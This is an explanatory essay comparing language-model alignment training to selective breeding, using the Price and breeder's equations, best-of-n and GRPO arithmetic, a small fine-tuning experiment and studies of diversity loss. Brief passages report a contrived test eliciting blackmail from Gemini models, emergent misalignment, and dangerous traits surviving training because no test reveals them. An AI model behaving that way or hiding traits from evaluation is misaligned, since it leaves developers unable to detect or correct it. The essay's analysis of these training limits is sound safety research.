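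The covariance has to exist among answers to the same prompt, because the formula describes probability moving only between those answers. Suppose a model always answers one prompt politely and another rudely. Politeness then does not vary among the answers to either prompt, so reward cannot change it, even if the polite answers score far higher.

### A worked example

If a safe answer earns a reward of 1, an unsafe answer earns 0, and β is 0.2, the formula divides the odds of an unsafe answer by exp(1/0.2), or about 148.

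If 20% of the model's answers to a prompt are unsafe, the odds of an unsafe answer fall from 1:4 to about 1:594, and the probability falls to about 0.17%. In a context where 90% of the answers are unsafe, perhaps because the user has presented the request as part of a story, the odds fall from 9:1 to about 1:16.5, and the probability falls only to about 5.7%.

The reward and the penalty are the same in both contexts, so the difference comes entirely from the starting frequency. In a million answers, the model would give about 1,700 unsafe ones in the first context and 57,000 in the second. To lower the unsafe rate in the second context to 0.17%, developers would have to raise the reward gap from 1 to about 1.7 or lower β to about 0.12.

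Neither probability reaches zero, because the formula multiplies one positive number by another. The formula also leaves the relative frequency of equally rewarded answers unchanged. If one kind of unsafe answer was ten times as common as another before training, and both earn a reward of 0, it will still be ten times as common afterward.

A step this large is far too big for the small-step approximation, which predicts a drop of 80 percentage points from 20%. With β at 10 the approximation works well, giving 18.4% where the exact formula gives 18.45%. Fifty steps of that size, each starting from the model the last one produced, divide the odds by the same factor of 148.

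But the effect does not accumulate if the penalty is always measured against the original model. Training settles at the optimum for that β, and repeating it changes nothing further, even though the model still gives both safe and unsafe answers. The late-flowering maize similarly stopped responding to artificial selection while it still had genetic variation, because natural selection worked against the breeder.

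Real training can also miss the optimum. Dymetman shows that when every reward is 1 or 0, the ideal policy converges, as β approaches zero, to the starting model with the failed answers removed and the successful ones in their original proportions. A neural network may be unable to represent that policy exactly, and the best policy it can represent may be much less varied. In one of Dymetman's examples, three of five possible answers are correct, and the ideal policy gives them 20%, 44% and 36% of the probability. One imperfect alternative is correct 93% of the time and nearly keeps these proportions, while another is correct 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the probability. Once β is below about 0.06, the second scores higher on the training objective, even though it leaves much less variation for later training to work on.

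### Keeping the best of several answers

Breeders often use truncation selection, in which they rank the animals and breed only from those above a cut-off. The nearest equivalent for a language model is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward function ranks them, and the developer keeps the top one. This does not change the weights, but it becomes a training method if the developer then fine-tunes the model on the top answers. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) mentions that Meta did this with its Llama 2 models.

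Selective breeding and best-of-n sampling fit the Price equation in the same way. If a breeder keeps the best fifth of a herd, the animals that breed have ω = 5 and the rest have ω = 0. The herd's average of the product ωs is then the average trait value of the chosen parents. Subtracting the herd's average trait value gives the selection differential S, so Cov(ω, s) = S. Fruit of Preterition's *Natural Selection*, a mathematical blog post, then derives R = h²S by adding an assumption about how much of the parents' advantage their offspring inherit. In best-of-n, the winner has ω = n and the other answers have ω = 0. The developer copies the winning answer whole, so the response would equal S if fine-tuning reproduced the winners perfectly.

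Keeping the best of n answers is slightly weaker selection than keeping the top 1/n of a large population. If rewards follow a bell curve, the best of four answers averages 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.27 for the top quarter. The best of 20 averages 1.87, compared with 2.06 for the top twentieth. The difference arises because each group of answers supplies one winner, even though some groups contain several excellent answers and others contain none. A breeder who kept the best animal from each pen, regardless of how the pens compared, would lose some of the possible gain for the same reason.

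Beirami and colleagues give the exact probability that the winner is a particular answer y, assuming that no two answers have the same reward:

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

F(y) is the chance that a random answer scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) is the chance that it scores strictly lower. The first term is the chance that nothing in the group scores higher than y, and the second removes the cases in which y was not in the group. If there are only two possible answers, one safe and one unsafe, the unsafe one is selected only when all n answers are unsafe. If the unsafe answer starts with probability ½, selection therefore reduces its probability to 1/2ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as n grows but never reaches zero.

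The table compares this with the reward formula for the two contexts in the worked example.

| Unsafe answers before | Reward formula, β = 0.2 | Best of 4 | Best of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.17% | 0.16% | Below 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 90% | 5.7% | 66% | 5.8% |

In the first context, keeping the best of four answers has almost the same effect as the formula. In the second, it has far less effect than the formula because all four answers are usually unsafe, which leaves the developer no safe answer to choose. Matching the formula there takes about 27 answers. The formula avoids this problem by assuming that every possible answer receives its reward.

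Researchers had commonly used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the starting model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. For n = 1,000 the formula gives about 5.9, but when there are two equally likely answers, the true divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. Very strong selection may therefore change a model much less than the formula implies.

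Other training methods differ in what they do with the losing answers. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) compares rejection fine-tuning, which trains only on successful answers, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. If one of four answers is correct, rejection fine-tuning imitates it and discards the rest. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the correct answer a weight of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The negative weights directly reduce the probability of the wrong answers.

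Rejection fine-tuning is truncation selection with a fixed standard. If all four answers to a prompt fail, it keeps none of them, whereas best-of-four would keep the least bad. Discarding an answer is less final than culling an animal before it breeds, because the model can still produce the discarded answer.

### What the algebra does not prove

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in one of every trillion answers. Developers write thousands of examples of the behaviour and fine-tune the model on them until the behaviour appears in half of all answers. The behaviour's ω is about 500 billion, the selection term is about 0.5 and the transmission term is zero. The whole change is therefore selection under the Price equation, although in any ordinary sense the developers taught the model something from outside.

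This follows from how the population is defined. In biology, a mutation can make an offspring differ from its parent, and the transmission term records that difference. In Soubki and colleagues' scheme, each text is its own type and can only become more or less common, so nothing can count as a mutation when the trait is measured from the answer. The condition about zero probabilities excludes almost nothing in a real language model. The Price equation therefore cannot show that safety training only changes the frequency of behaviours that were already there.

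Biologists have argued about the equation for similar reasons. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to a footballer's remark that you win by scoring more goals than the other team, which is true but unhelpful. Gardner replies that the remark would help a child who doesn't know the aim of the game, and that the equation is useful because it defines selection. Both sides accept that the equation is an identity, meaning that it is true by definition. Soubki and colleagues found that it closely matched the changes they measured in sycophancy and in internal features. This is good evidence that their sampling was accurate, but not evidence about how training works, because the equation would have matched any other process equally well.

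The equation cannot forecast an update, because calculating ω requires the updated model's probabilities. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* makes the same point about cultural change, where the two terms restate a difference researchers have already measured and do not predict the next generation. Soubki and colleagues likewise describe their method as accounting. Predicting later steps would require further assumptions about how the policy changes, much as the breeder's equation depends on an assumption about inheritance.

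The same algebra fits processes that have little in common. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) uses it to describe natural selection, Bayesian updating, Newton's method for finding the maximum of a function, and several versions of gradient descent. In his 2026 paper, Frank reduces it to a rule for the change in a product, Δ(bx) = bΔx + x′Δb, where x′ is the new value of x. Economists use this rule to divide the wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in education and a part due to different pay for the same education. The rule applies to the two groups even though neither evolved from the other.

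The reward formula is a stronger claim, and experiments could prove it wrong. If it describes a training run, equally rewarded answers to the same prompt must keep their relative frequencies. If rewards differ by at most 1 and β is 0.2, no answer can become more than about 148 times as common as it was. A behaviour that began at one answer in a million could reach at most about 148 in a million, so a rise to half of all answers would show that the formula does not describe that run. This limit depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and Dymetman notes that some recent work recommends dropping that penalty.

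## Is gradient descent enough like selection for the comparison to hold?

The comparison holds fairly well when a model learns from scored samples of its own answers, and poorly when it learns from text that someone else wrote. Even in the first case, gradient descent differs from selection in an important way, because all of a model's answers depend on the same weights, so rewarding one answer can change others that never appeared in training.

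### Computing an improvement instead of waiting for one

A breeder has to wait for a good animal to be born, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to change every weight in the model to improve the result. It may therefore not seem to need any existing variation.

Whether gradient descent is enough like selection depends on where the answers used in training come from. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply the target answer, and the gradient points towards it however improbable it is. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm estimates the gradient from answers that the model has sampled. When all the sampled answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the GRPO algorithm that Soubki and colleagues used gives them all a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

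A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers a prompt safely with probability p and unsafely otherwise, and one adjustable number sets the logarithm of the odds of a safe answer. If safe answers earn 1 and unsafe ones 0, the average reward is p, and its gradient is p(1 − p). Imitating a safe answer means maximising log p, whose gradient is 1 − p.

Biologists describe pure selection with the replicator equation:

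dp/dt = p(r − r̄)

Here p is the frequency of a type, r is its fitness or reward, and r̄ is the average of r. In the example, p changes at a rate of p(1 − p), so the log-odds rise at a constant rate of 1. The table compares how fast the log-odds rise under each rule. Step sizes are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is down each column.

| Probability of a safe answer | Pure selection | Reward, ordinary gradient | Imitation of a safe answer |
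|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0.000001 | About 1 |

Ordinary gradient descent on a reward therefore depends on existing variation even more than selection does. GRPO makes up part of the difference by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With very large groups of answers, this would raise the one-in-a-million figure to about 0.001. Imitation works at nearly full strength even on a behaviour the model almost never shows.

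### One set of weights and no population of models

A herd contains many animals, while a training run usually has one model. One reply is that the breeder's equation is itself a gradient equation. Fruit of Preterition derives this form by regrouping the terms:

R = h²S = (V_A / V_P) × S = V_A × (S / V_P) = V_A β

The selection gradient, β, is the slope of relative fitness against the trait. In the earlier example of a herd with a mean of 100, V_P is 100, V_A is 30 and S is 14. So β is 14/100 = 0.14, and the response is 30 × 0.14 = 4.2, as before. The biologist Russell Lande extended the equation to several traits in the 1970s. *Direct From Darwin* (Grimmer, 2026) calls Lande's version "literally gradient ascent".

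With several traits, a table of variances and covariances replaces V_A. Suppose a breeder would gain equally from raising either of two traits, so the gradient is (1, 1). If the herd has a variance of 4 in the first trait and none in the second, the trait averages move by (4, 0) in the next generation. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 would move them by (1, 1).

Frank describes selection and gradient descent with one formula, in which change equals a metric times a force (the slope of performance), plus bias and noise. In selection the metric is the population's covariance, while in plain gradient descent it is a constant. Frank also shows that as a population narrows to a single point, the slopes become ordinary gradients, so the formula covers a single set of weights. This answers the objection that gradient descent has no population, but only formally. A breeder cannot change a trait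 that doesn't vary, because the metric is zero in that direction, and plain gradient descent doesn't have that metric. Frank calls the law "simply a notational partition" of change, and it does not show that training needs standing variation.

Grimmer tries to establish more than a shared form. The model is an asexual population in which mutation is random, individuals differ only slightly, and fitness may change between generations but does not depend on how common a type is. A small group within that population climbs the fitness gradient while drifting at random. The covariance of the drift has to be approximately

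μ²I − (V_next − V_now)

where μ is the typical size of a mutation, I is the identity matrix, and V is the group's variance in each of two successive generations. If the variance stays constant, the drift equals the variation that mutation adds. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard form that estimates each step from a random batch of examples, becomes a faithful simulation of this population once someone adds noise of this kind. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also needs a change to its momentum term, which carries past steps forward into the present one.

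The equivalence is real, but it gives little support to the comparison with breeding. The members of Grimmer's population are alternative settings of the weights, and mutation constantly supplies new ones. If training worked this way, a model should not run out of variation as a closed herd does. The population also lacks recombination, which is how breeders produce descendants that far exceed the founders.

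A more useful reply is that selection does not need a second model. The population can be one model's answers, as it is in the scheme of Soubki and colleagues.

### Natural gradients and selection

The size of a gradient step depends on how one measures distance. Ordinary gradient descent uses how far the weights move, while natural gradient descent uses how much the model's output probabilities change. For small steps, the second measure is equivalent to KL divergence, which developers penalise in reinforcement learning.

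If every answer's probability can change independently, a natural gradient step on average reward follows the replicator equation exactly. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) derives the same correspondence for populations and adds that selection stops when phenotype covariance reaches zero. This match depends on the choice of distance. *Momentum Accelerates Evolutionary Dynamics* (2020) distinguishes the replicator equation from ordinary gradient ascent applied directly to frequencies. Under ordinary gradient ascent, an answer's probability changes at a rate equal to its reward minus the unweighted average reward of all possible answers, so a well-rewarded answer could rise even from zero.

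Language models compute a score for each possible next token and convert the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes gradient descent through a softmax as a "warped" version of the replicator equation. Both rules concentrate probability on the best-rewarded options, but only the replicator equation preserves the ratios among them.

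The warping can be large. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, a second correct answer 4% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 56%. Under pure selection, the correct answers have 90% and 9% by the time the wrong one has fallen to 1%, still a ratio of 10 to 1. If ordinary gradient descent adjusts a separate score for each answer, the correct answers have about 98% and 1% at the same point. The second correct answer has become rarer than it was at the start, although it received full reward every time. This loss doesn't depend on chance, unlike the loss of useful variants that biologists would expect in a small population.

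### Answers that share weights

The example also assumes that each answer has its own score. Soubki and colleagues' toy policy works this way, so the answer probabilities for a prompt outside the current batch do not change. A real model cannot give every answer its own score because it has far fewer weights than there are possible texts, and changing one weight affects many answers.

Selection may lead to a set of probabilities that no setting of the weights can produce. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022) proved in *Conjugate Natural Selection* that the natural gradient then gives the closest available approximation, the one with the smallest average squared error in the growth rates.

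Suppose two prompts are equally common, and a model answers each safely half the time. A single parameter sets the log-odds of a safe answer to both. Developers reward safe answers to the first prompt and ignore the second. Selection would raise the log-odds at a rate of 1 on the first prompt and would not change them on the second. The natural gradient raises both at a rate of ½, so safe answers to the second prompt become more common even if that prompt never appears in training.

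If a model is always polite on one prompt and always rude on another, pure selection cannot make it more polite on either. But because gradient descent updates weights that all prompts share, rewarding politeness on a third prompt, where the model is only sometimes polite, could change the rude answers too. Sampled answers must still differ in reward on at least one prompt, but not on every prompt where behaviour changes.

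Shared weights also weaken the rule that selection cannot create anything. Under the replicator equation, a type with a frequency of zero stays at zero, but Raab and colleagues point out that a natural gradient on shared parameters can bring an eliminated type back. In a language model, a behaviour too rare to sample may become common because training rewarded something related to it. This can help, as when refusals spread to requests nobody tested. It can also do harm, and Soubki and colleagues cite emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in other ways.

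The theorem covers natural gradients, whereas developers mostly use methods that need less computation. It gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to resemble selection, but it does not bound how far an actual training run can differ from selection.

### Text from outside as migration

Breeders can bring in animals from another herd. If a share m of the next generation's genes comes from outside, the frequency of a variant becomes

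(1 − m)p + m p_out

where p is its frequency in the herd and p_out its frequency among the newcomers. Nobody has to select anything for the variant to spread.

Fine-tuning on outside text works in a similar way. Suppose a model shows some behaviour once in a million answers. Developers mix 90% of its own unfiltered answers with 10% written by people, and every human-written answer shows the behaviour. A model that imitated the mixture perfectly would show the behaviour about 10% of the time. If developers repeated this with fresh answers from each new model, the rate would be 19% after two rounds and 65% after ten. Selection would have to make the behaviour 100,000 times as common to match the first round.

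This is closer to migration than to mutation, though the equations allow either. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) combines selection with a mutation term and notes that in a learning model this term may represent exploration or imitation.

A demonstration doesn't count as a migrant just because someone else wrote it. If a model already refuses a request 30% of the time, training it on refusals written by someone else mostly makes an existing behaviour more common. Whether a demonstration is a migrant depends on how often the model already shows the behaviour in any wording, because the exact wording of any long answer is improbable.

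A training curve that looks like selection is weak evidence that selection caused it, because learning can produce the same curve. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) analyses a lineage of agents that must decide when to put a task ahead of a competing objective. The lineage can learn a policy by recording what earned reward and passing it on, as in fine-tuning on human responses, or it can reach the same policy by selection alone. If the initial tendencies follow a particular family of bell-like or U-shaped curves, the population average changes in exactly the same way under both processes.

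### Which training methods fit best

The ranking below depends mostly on whether the model wrote the answers and whether a score determined which of them became more common. The ranking is an inference from the mechanisms, and an experiment could overturn it.

| Training method | Who writes the text | Fit with selection on standing variation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers | The model | Best |
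| Reinforcement learning on the current model's answers | The model | Close, though gradients can favour answers that are already common |
| Preference optimisation | The model or others | Close if the model wrote both answers in each pair, weaker otherwise |
| Fine-tuning on outside demonstrations | People or another model | Poor, because it can bring in new behaviour |
| Continued pretraining on new documents | The documents' authors | Worst, because it brings in outside text with no scoring of the model's answers |

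Filtered fine-tuning comes first because it trains the model to copy the answers that pass the filter. In the example with two correct answers, a model that learned the filtered set perfectly would give them probabilities of 91% and 9%, which preserves their ratio. Reinforcement learning is more like breeding over many generations because it samples new answers as the model changes, but its gradients can distort the ratio. The difference between the first two rows is small, and a badly fitted model could reverse it.

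The bottom of the ranking is more secure. It also agrees with the earlier evidence from *Rewriting or Reweighting?* on inherited internal patterns.

Most assistants are trained with several of these methods. Developers may introduce a way of refusing through demonstrations, then use reinforcement learning to make it common. By the second stage it counts as standing variation, even though the base model hardly ever showed it. Whether training "only selects" therefore depends on which model one takes as the starting point.

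### The dispute over evolution as a guide to AI

The argument over Yudkowsky and Soares's book is about the larger question of what a powerful AI would want. Based on the example of contraception, they expect training to produce mistargeted goals too. On the book's website, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* compares the developers' role to that of natural selection, not to that of an engineer designing a machine from first principles. It also predicts complications from any method of growing a superintelligence, including methods with no parallel in biology. Their argument therefore does not require gradient descent to be the same as evolution, and *Resources for Chapter 4* lists the differences between the two among the book's topics.

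Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against a related prediction, that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour fails to keep up. Pope argues that humans' rapid rise, which looks like a precedent, happened for reasons specific to how animals learn and evolve. Animals learn throughout their lives, but they lose almost all of that learning when they die and pass on only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent writes what a model learns straight into the weights, and the next training step starts from there.

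Pope also rejects a version of the analogy that puts programmers in evolution's place. In a passage quoted in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he argues that programmers choose an optimiser for reasons quite different from the causes that led evolution to one. The response calls it "quite a leap" to rule out evolution as evidence of any kind, and argues that the same standard would exclude most arguments from comparable cases. That is a fair reply to the strongest form of Pope's claim, but the mechanisms still differ, so the human precedent is weaker evidence for a sudden jump than it first seems.

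Comparing training to selective breeding is a middle position that predates the 2026 proposal. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called natural selection a relatively weak analogy because developers can deliberately shape training. He expected humans bred for friendliness to be friendly across the present range of human abilities, though the method might fail far beyond it. The 2026 proposal adds that gradient descent adjusts weights much more precisely than a breeder can change genes, and that language models can represent concepts such as human welfare, which no genome encodes.

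A defender of the book's argument replies that selection controls a trait only if the trait affects which variants are kept. A tiger is bright orange, but its prey cannot easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the colour. Similarly, developers might leave a dangerous trait in place because none of their tests reveals it.

Another exchange bears more closely on standing variation. Yudkowsky points out that humans came to love ice cream, which did nothing for their ancestors' reproduction. *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* summarises Pope's reply that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against the desire for it, whereas developers can penalise behaviour they don't want. This does give developers an advantage, but a penalty can act on a behaviour only if training includes a situation that could bring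 it out, the model shows it there, and the developers recognise it. Shared weights may carry the penalty's effect to other situations, but the equations don't guarantee this.

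## When does alignment training stall?

Alignment training stalls when the answers it compares no longer differ in reward. The model may have stopped producing different answers, it may produce them too rarely for them to appear in a sample, or the scoring may give them the same reward. All three causes can produce the same flat training curve, and a model can stop improving while it still gives unsafe answers.

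### Groups of answers with the same reward

GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, weights each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average. If all eight answers to a prompt are safe, or all eight are unsafe, every weight is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that with pass-or-fail rewards, only groups with both a pass and a failure have non-zero weights.

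In the earlier worked example, training reduced the unsafe rate on one prompt from 20% to about 0.17%, or 1 in 595. The chance that a group of eight answers then contains an unsafe one is

1 − (1 − 1/595)⁸ ≈ 1.3%

Nearly 99% of groups therefore produce no reward-driven change. If every prompt had this unsafe rate and each update used 16 prompts, as in the sycophancy experiment by Soubki and colleagues, about four updates in five would include no unsafe answer, even though the model could still give one.

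The pressure is strong but rarely applied. A single unsafe answer among eight gets a weight of −2.65, whereas each unsafe answer gets −1 when half the group is unsafe. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports this pattern in real training, where most weights shrank towards zero as accuracy rose, while a dwindling share of failures received increasingly negative weights.

The larger weights do not make up for the rarity. Suppose again that one adjustable number sets the log-odds of a safe answer. When the unsafe rate is 0.17%, the average push on that number is about 1/76 of the push at 20%. As the rate falls further, the push shrinks roughly in proportion, so each halving of the rate takes about twice as many updates as the one before. Under pure selection, every halving would take the same time.

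Groups also stop being informative when safe answers are rare. If 90% of a model's answers are unsafe, 43% of groups of eight contain no safe answer, and if 99.9% are unsafe, about 99% of groups contain none. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compares two versions of GRPO at several points in training. The model performed worse when every answer failed on a larger share of problems, with a correlation of −0.86. A weaker model would fail more problems completely anyway, so the correlation doesn't prove that the lost updates caused the difference.

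*DeShortcut-Align* (2026), a paper on safety training, uses the same mathematics to justify leaving out prompts that a model always passes or always fails. This saves computation, but developers have only a sample of answers from which to judge whether a model always passes a prompt. If a model answers a prompt unsafely 0.17% of the time, a screening of eight answers would find no unsafe ones almost 99% of the time, and the prompt would then be left out of training.

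The model's behaviour on that prompt can still change when the weight is zero, because updates from other prompts change the shared parameters. If developers penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, that penalty also still applies and tends to push unsafe answers back towards their original frequency.

### A breeding experiment with small models

In 2026 a researcher tested the comparison with breeding on two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, after fine-tuning them to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. Each model then went through several rounds of selection. In each round, the model wrote six answers to each prompt, and a judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred. The researcher then fine-tuned the model on the kept answers and measured the disposition again on separate prompts.

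For gambling, the measure was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, the trained model answered three questions about its own coding habits, and the base model scored the answers from 0 (secure) to 1 (insecure).

In each round, spread was the standard deviation of the six answers' scores, and agreement was the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Their product should roughly equal the selection differential, which here is the average score of the kept answers minus the average of all six. The textbook formula also multiplies by a factor for how strictly the breeder selects, but for the best two of six that factor is about 0.95, so leaving it out makes little difference.

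If the spread is 0.3 and the agreement is 0.5, the kept answers should score about 0.15 above the average. If all six answers take the gamble, the spread is zero, and even a perfect judge changes nothing. The agreement is zero if the judge's preferences are unrelated to risk, and in that case more varied answers do not help.

Across 367 rounds, the product explained 80% of the variance in the selection differential. Part of this fit is arithmetic, because the same preferences determined both the agreement and the choice of answers. The forecasts are a better test. Using only first-round measurements, the researcher predicted where each run would end with an average error of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change.

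Most of the change came in the first round, when the measured value moved by an average of 0.31. After four rounds it had moved by only 0.43. The runs then levelled off, like the selected lines of maize and chickens that reached plateaus.

The simplest forecasting rule was that the next value would equal the average of the kept answers. In the breeder's equation, this means that the response equals the selection differential, which implies a heritability near one. A high heritability makes sense because fine-tuning copies whole answers. But the rule was only moderately accurate, with an average error of 0.081 over 340 rounds, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change.

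Evidence from larger models also suggests that inheritance is less simple. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that filtering undesirable examples out of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often worked surprisingly poorly. The traits studied in Gemini models included negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. If a model simply moved to the average score of its training examples, filtering out the examples that showed a trait should have removed most of it.

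The researcher also restarted one stalled run and reversed another. In the first, the value had stopped moving because the candidate answers had become too alike. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value began to move again. In the second, risk-taking had climbed almost to the top of the scale. It came back down when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the less risky answer. This suggests that safer answers were still available, much as the maize's rapid response to reversed selection showed that it still had genetic variation. Each intervention was tried in only one run.

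One person did the whole project in five weeks, as part of a course. It used short runs on two families of small models and tested only one training method, fine-tuning on selected answers. That method should fit the breeding comparison best, so the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

One weakness of the forecasts was that a judge's agreement with a trait depends on the answers it compares, and training keeps changing those answers. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, shifts in agreement raised some values and lowered others.

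### When chance keeps supplying variation

Researchers had already used the breeder's equation to study models trained on their own output. In *Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning*, Yoon, Hu and colleagues (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures it had made. Quality declined in every setting they tried, including when 90% of the training images were real.

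The pictures declined in different ways depending on the guidance scale, which controls how closely an image follows its prompt. A high setting produced repetitive patterns and saturated colours, while a low one produced blur. Yoon and colleagues treated the amount of fine detail in an image as a trait and the guidance scale as selective breeding for more or less of it.

In their model, selection leaves a fraction c of the trait's variance, and each new round adds fresh random variance, σ_E². The total variance V therefore settles where

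V = cV + σ_E²

which gives V = σ_E²/(1 − c). The variance stops shrinking, but the average keeps moving by the same amount in every round.

If each round keeps the top half of a bell curve, c is about 0.36 and the average eventually moves by 0.36σ_E per round. If it keeps only the top 5%, c is about 0.14 and the average moves by 0.31σ_E. Stricter selection ends up slower because it leaves less variation for the next round.

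This population never reaches a plateau, because chance differences become heritable. An accidental feature of a generated image can enter the next training set, whereas a cow that gives more milk because of good feed does not pass that advantage to her calves. Chance therefore supplies some of the new heritable variation that mutation supplies in animals.

A weakness of the theory is its assumption that the next round inherits only part of the selected images' advantage but all of their variance. It is not obvious why training would treat the two differently. Yoon and colleagues also did not actually select images. To match the measured curves, they represented high guidance as selection of the top 5% and low guidance as selection of the bottom 30%. The match shows that the equations can describe the decline, but it is weak evidence about the cause.

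Text may behave differently from images. A language model that trains repeatedly on finite samples of its own writing can lose rare words by chance, as a small herd loses rare alleles. Yoon and colleagues describe this loss as irreversible, so self-training on text could exhaust useful variation even without selection.

### How much variety post-training removes

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this loss in the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 models. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and compared the answers' meanings. The Think models learn to write out their reasoning before answering, while the Instruct models answer directly. The RL-Zero models, mentioned earlier, are trained with reinforcement learning alone.

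| Line of models | Change at supervised fine-tuning | Change at preference optimisation | Change at reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

The changes are percentages of the base model's diversity. On average, 16 answers from a base model contained the equivalent of about 3.4 distinct meanings, compared with about 1.8 for a fully trained Think or Instruct model. Although the meanings converged, the wording stayed varied and became more varied on some tasks.

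The Think line's sharp early loss of diversity is probably explained by supervised fine-tuning on answers from only two other models. Preference optimisation then changed diversity very little, since its preferred and rejected answers were already similar. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model but trained on examples from more sources, and it recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, much as an inbred herd regains genetic variation when outside animals are brought in.

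Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct answers alone. On one test of following instructions, 83% of the loss remained, but on one programming test less than 10% did. RL-Zero's answers were more diverse but less accurate. It solved 50 to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems on the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think.

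Training studies often track variety using entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads probability over possible outputs. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) derives that a small update lowers entropy when it rewards an already likely answer or penalises an unlikely one. By this rule, safety training that rewards a model's usual refusals and penalises its rare unsafe answers reduces variety in both ways.

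*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) reports that low entropy limits the size of later updates, which would explain why training slows. But low entropy need not mean poor performance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that some researchers have improved models by minimising entropy. Entropy also includes differences in wording that don't affect reward, so a model that phrases the same refusal in a hundred ways could have high entropy and still leave training nothing to select.

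### What kind of stall is it?

Developers could tell these stalls apart by sampling many more answers and by scoring the existing ones again with a better judge.

| Why training stalled | Many more answers, same judge | Same answers, better judge |
|---|---|---|
| No variation left | Rewards remain equal | Rewards remain equal |
| Variation not sampled | A few answers earn a different reward | Rewards remain equal |
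| Judge does not discriminate | Rewards remain equal | Differences appear |

The boundary between the first two rows depends on how many answers developers can sample, because a language model assigns some probability to almost every text. If 10,000 answers to a prompt contain no unsafe ones, the true rate is probably below 0.03%, but it could still be one in 10,000.

In an experiment on political opinions, training probably failed to sample existing variation. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues gave eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B different mixtures of the answers that most Democrats and most Republicans chose in surveys. The copies ranged from never siding with the Democratic majority to siding with it 99% of the time. Liu and colleagues then tried to bring each copy back to an even balance.

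A second round of supervised fine-tuning worked for all eleven copies when between 40 and 60% of its examples favoured one side. Direct preference optimisation needed a clear majority of opposing opinions to correct the most extreme copies. Training sequences that included GRPO could not restore the balance in some copies, whatever the mixture of opinions.

Each question had only two to five possible answers, so an extreme copy could in principle always choose the opposing one, but it rarely would. Liu and colleagues suggest, in explaining a related result, that GRPO gets a weaker signal when most sampled answers are the same. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the developers supply the answer the copy rarely gives.

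In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the judge did not choose between answers based on the trait. They followed small Llama and Qwen models through supervised fine-tuning and then preference optimisation, and checked whether answers on topics such as immigration were supportive, neutral or opposed. Supervised fine-tuning quickly set the models' positions, and standard preference data usually changed them less. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions and differed mainly in style.

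Some of the later changes were too large to call minimal, as Bhatia and colleagues do. One preference method raised support for climate action by 27 percentage points. However, a further experiment supports their explanation. They wrote pairs of answers, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When they marked the supportive answer as preferred, direct preference optimisation raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points. When they preferred the opposing answer, which the model rarely gave, its position shifted only partway.

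Another method, proximal policy optimisation, hardly changed the models even with these contrasting pairs. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to its penalty for diverging from the starting model, and a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. Training can therefore stall even when answers vary and the judge can distinguish between them.

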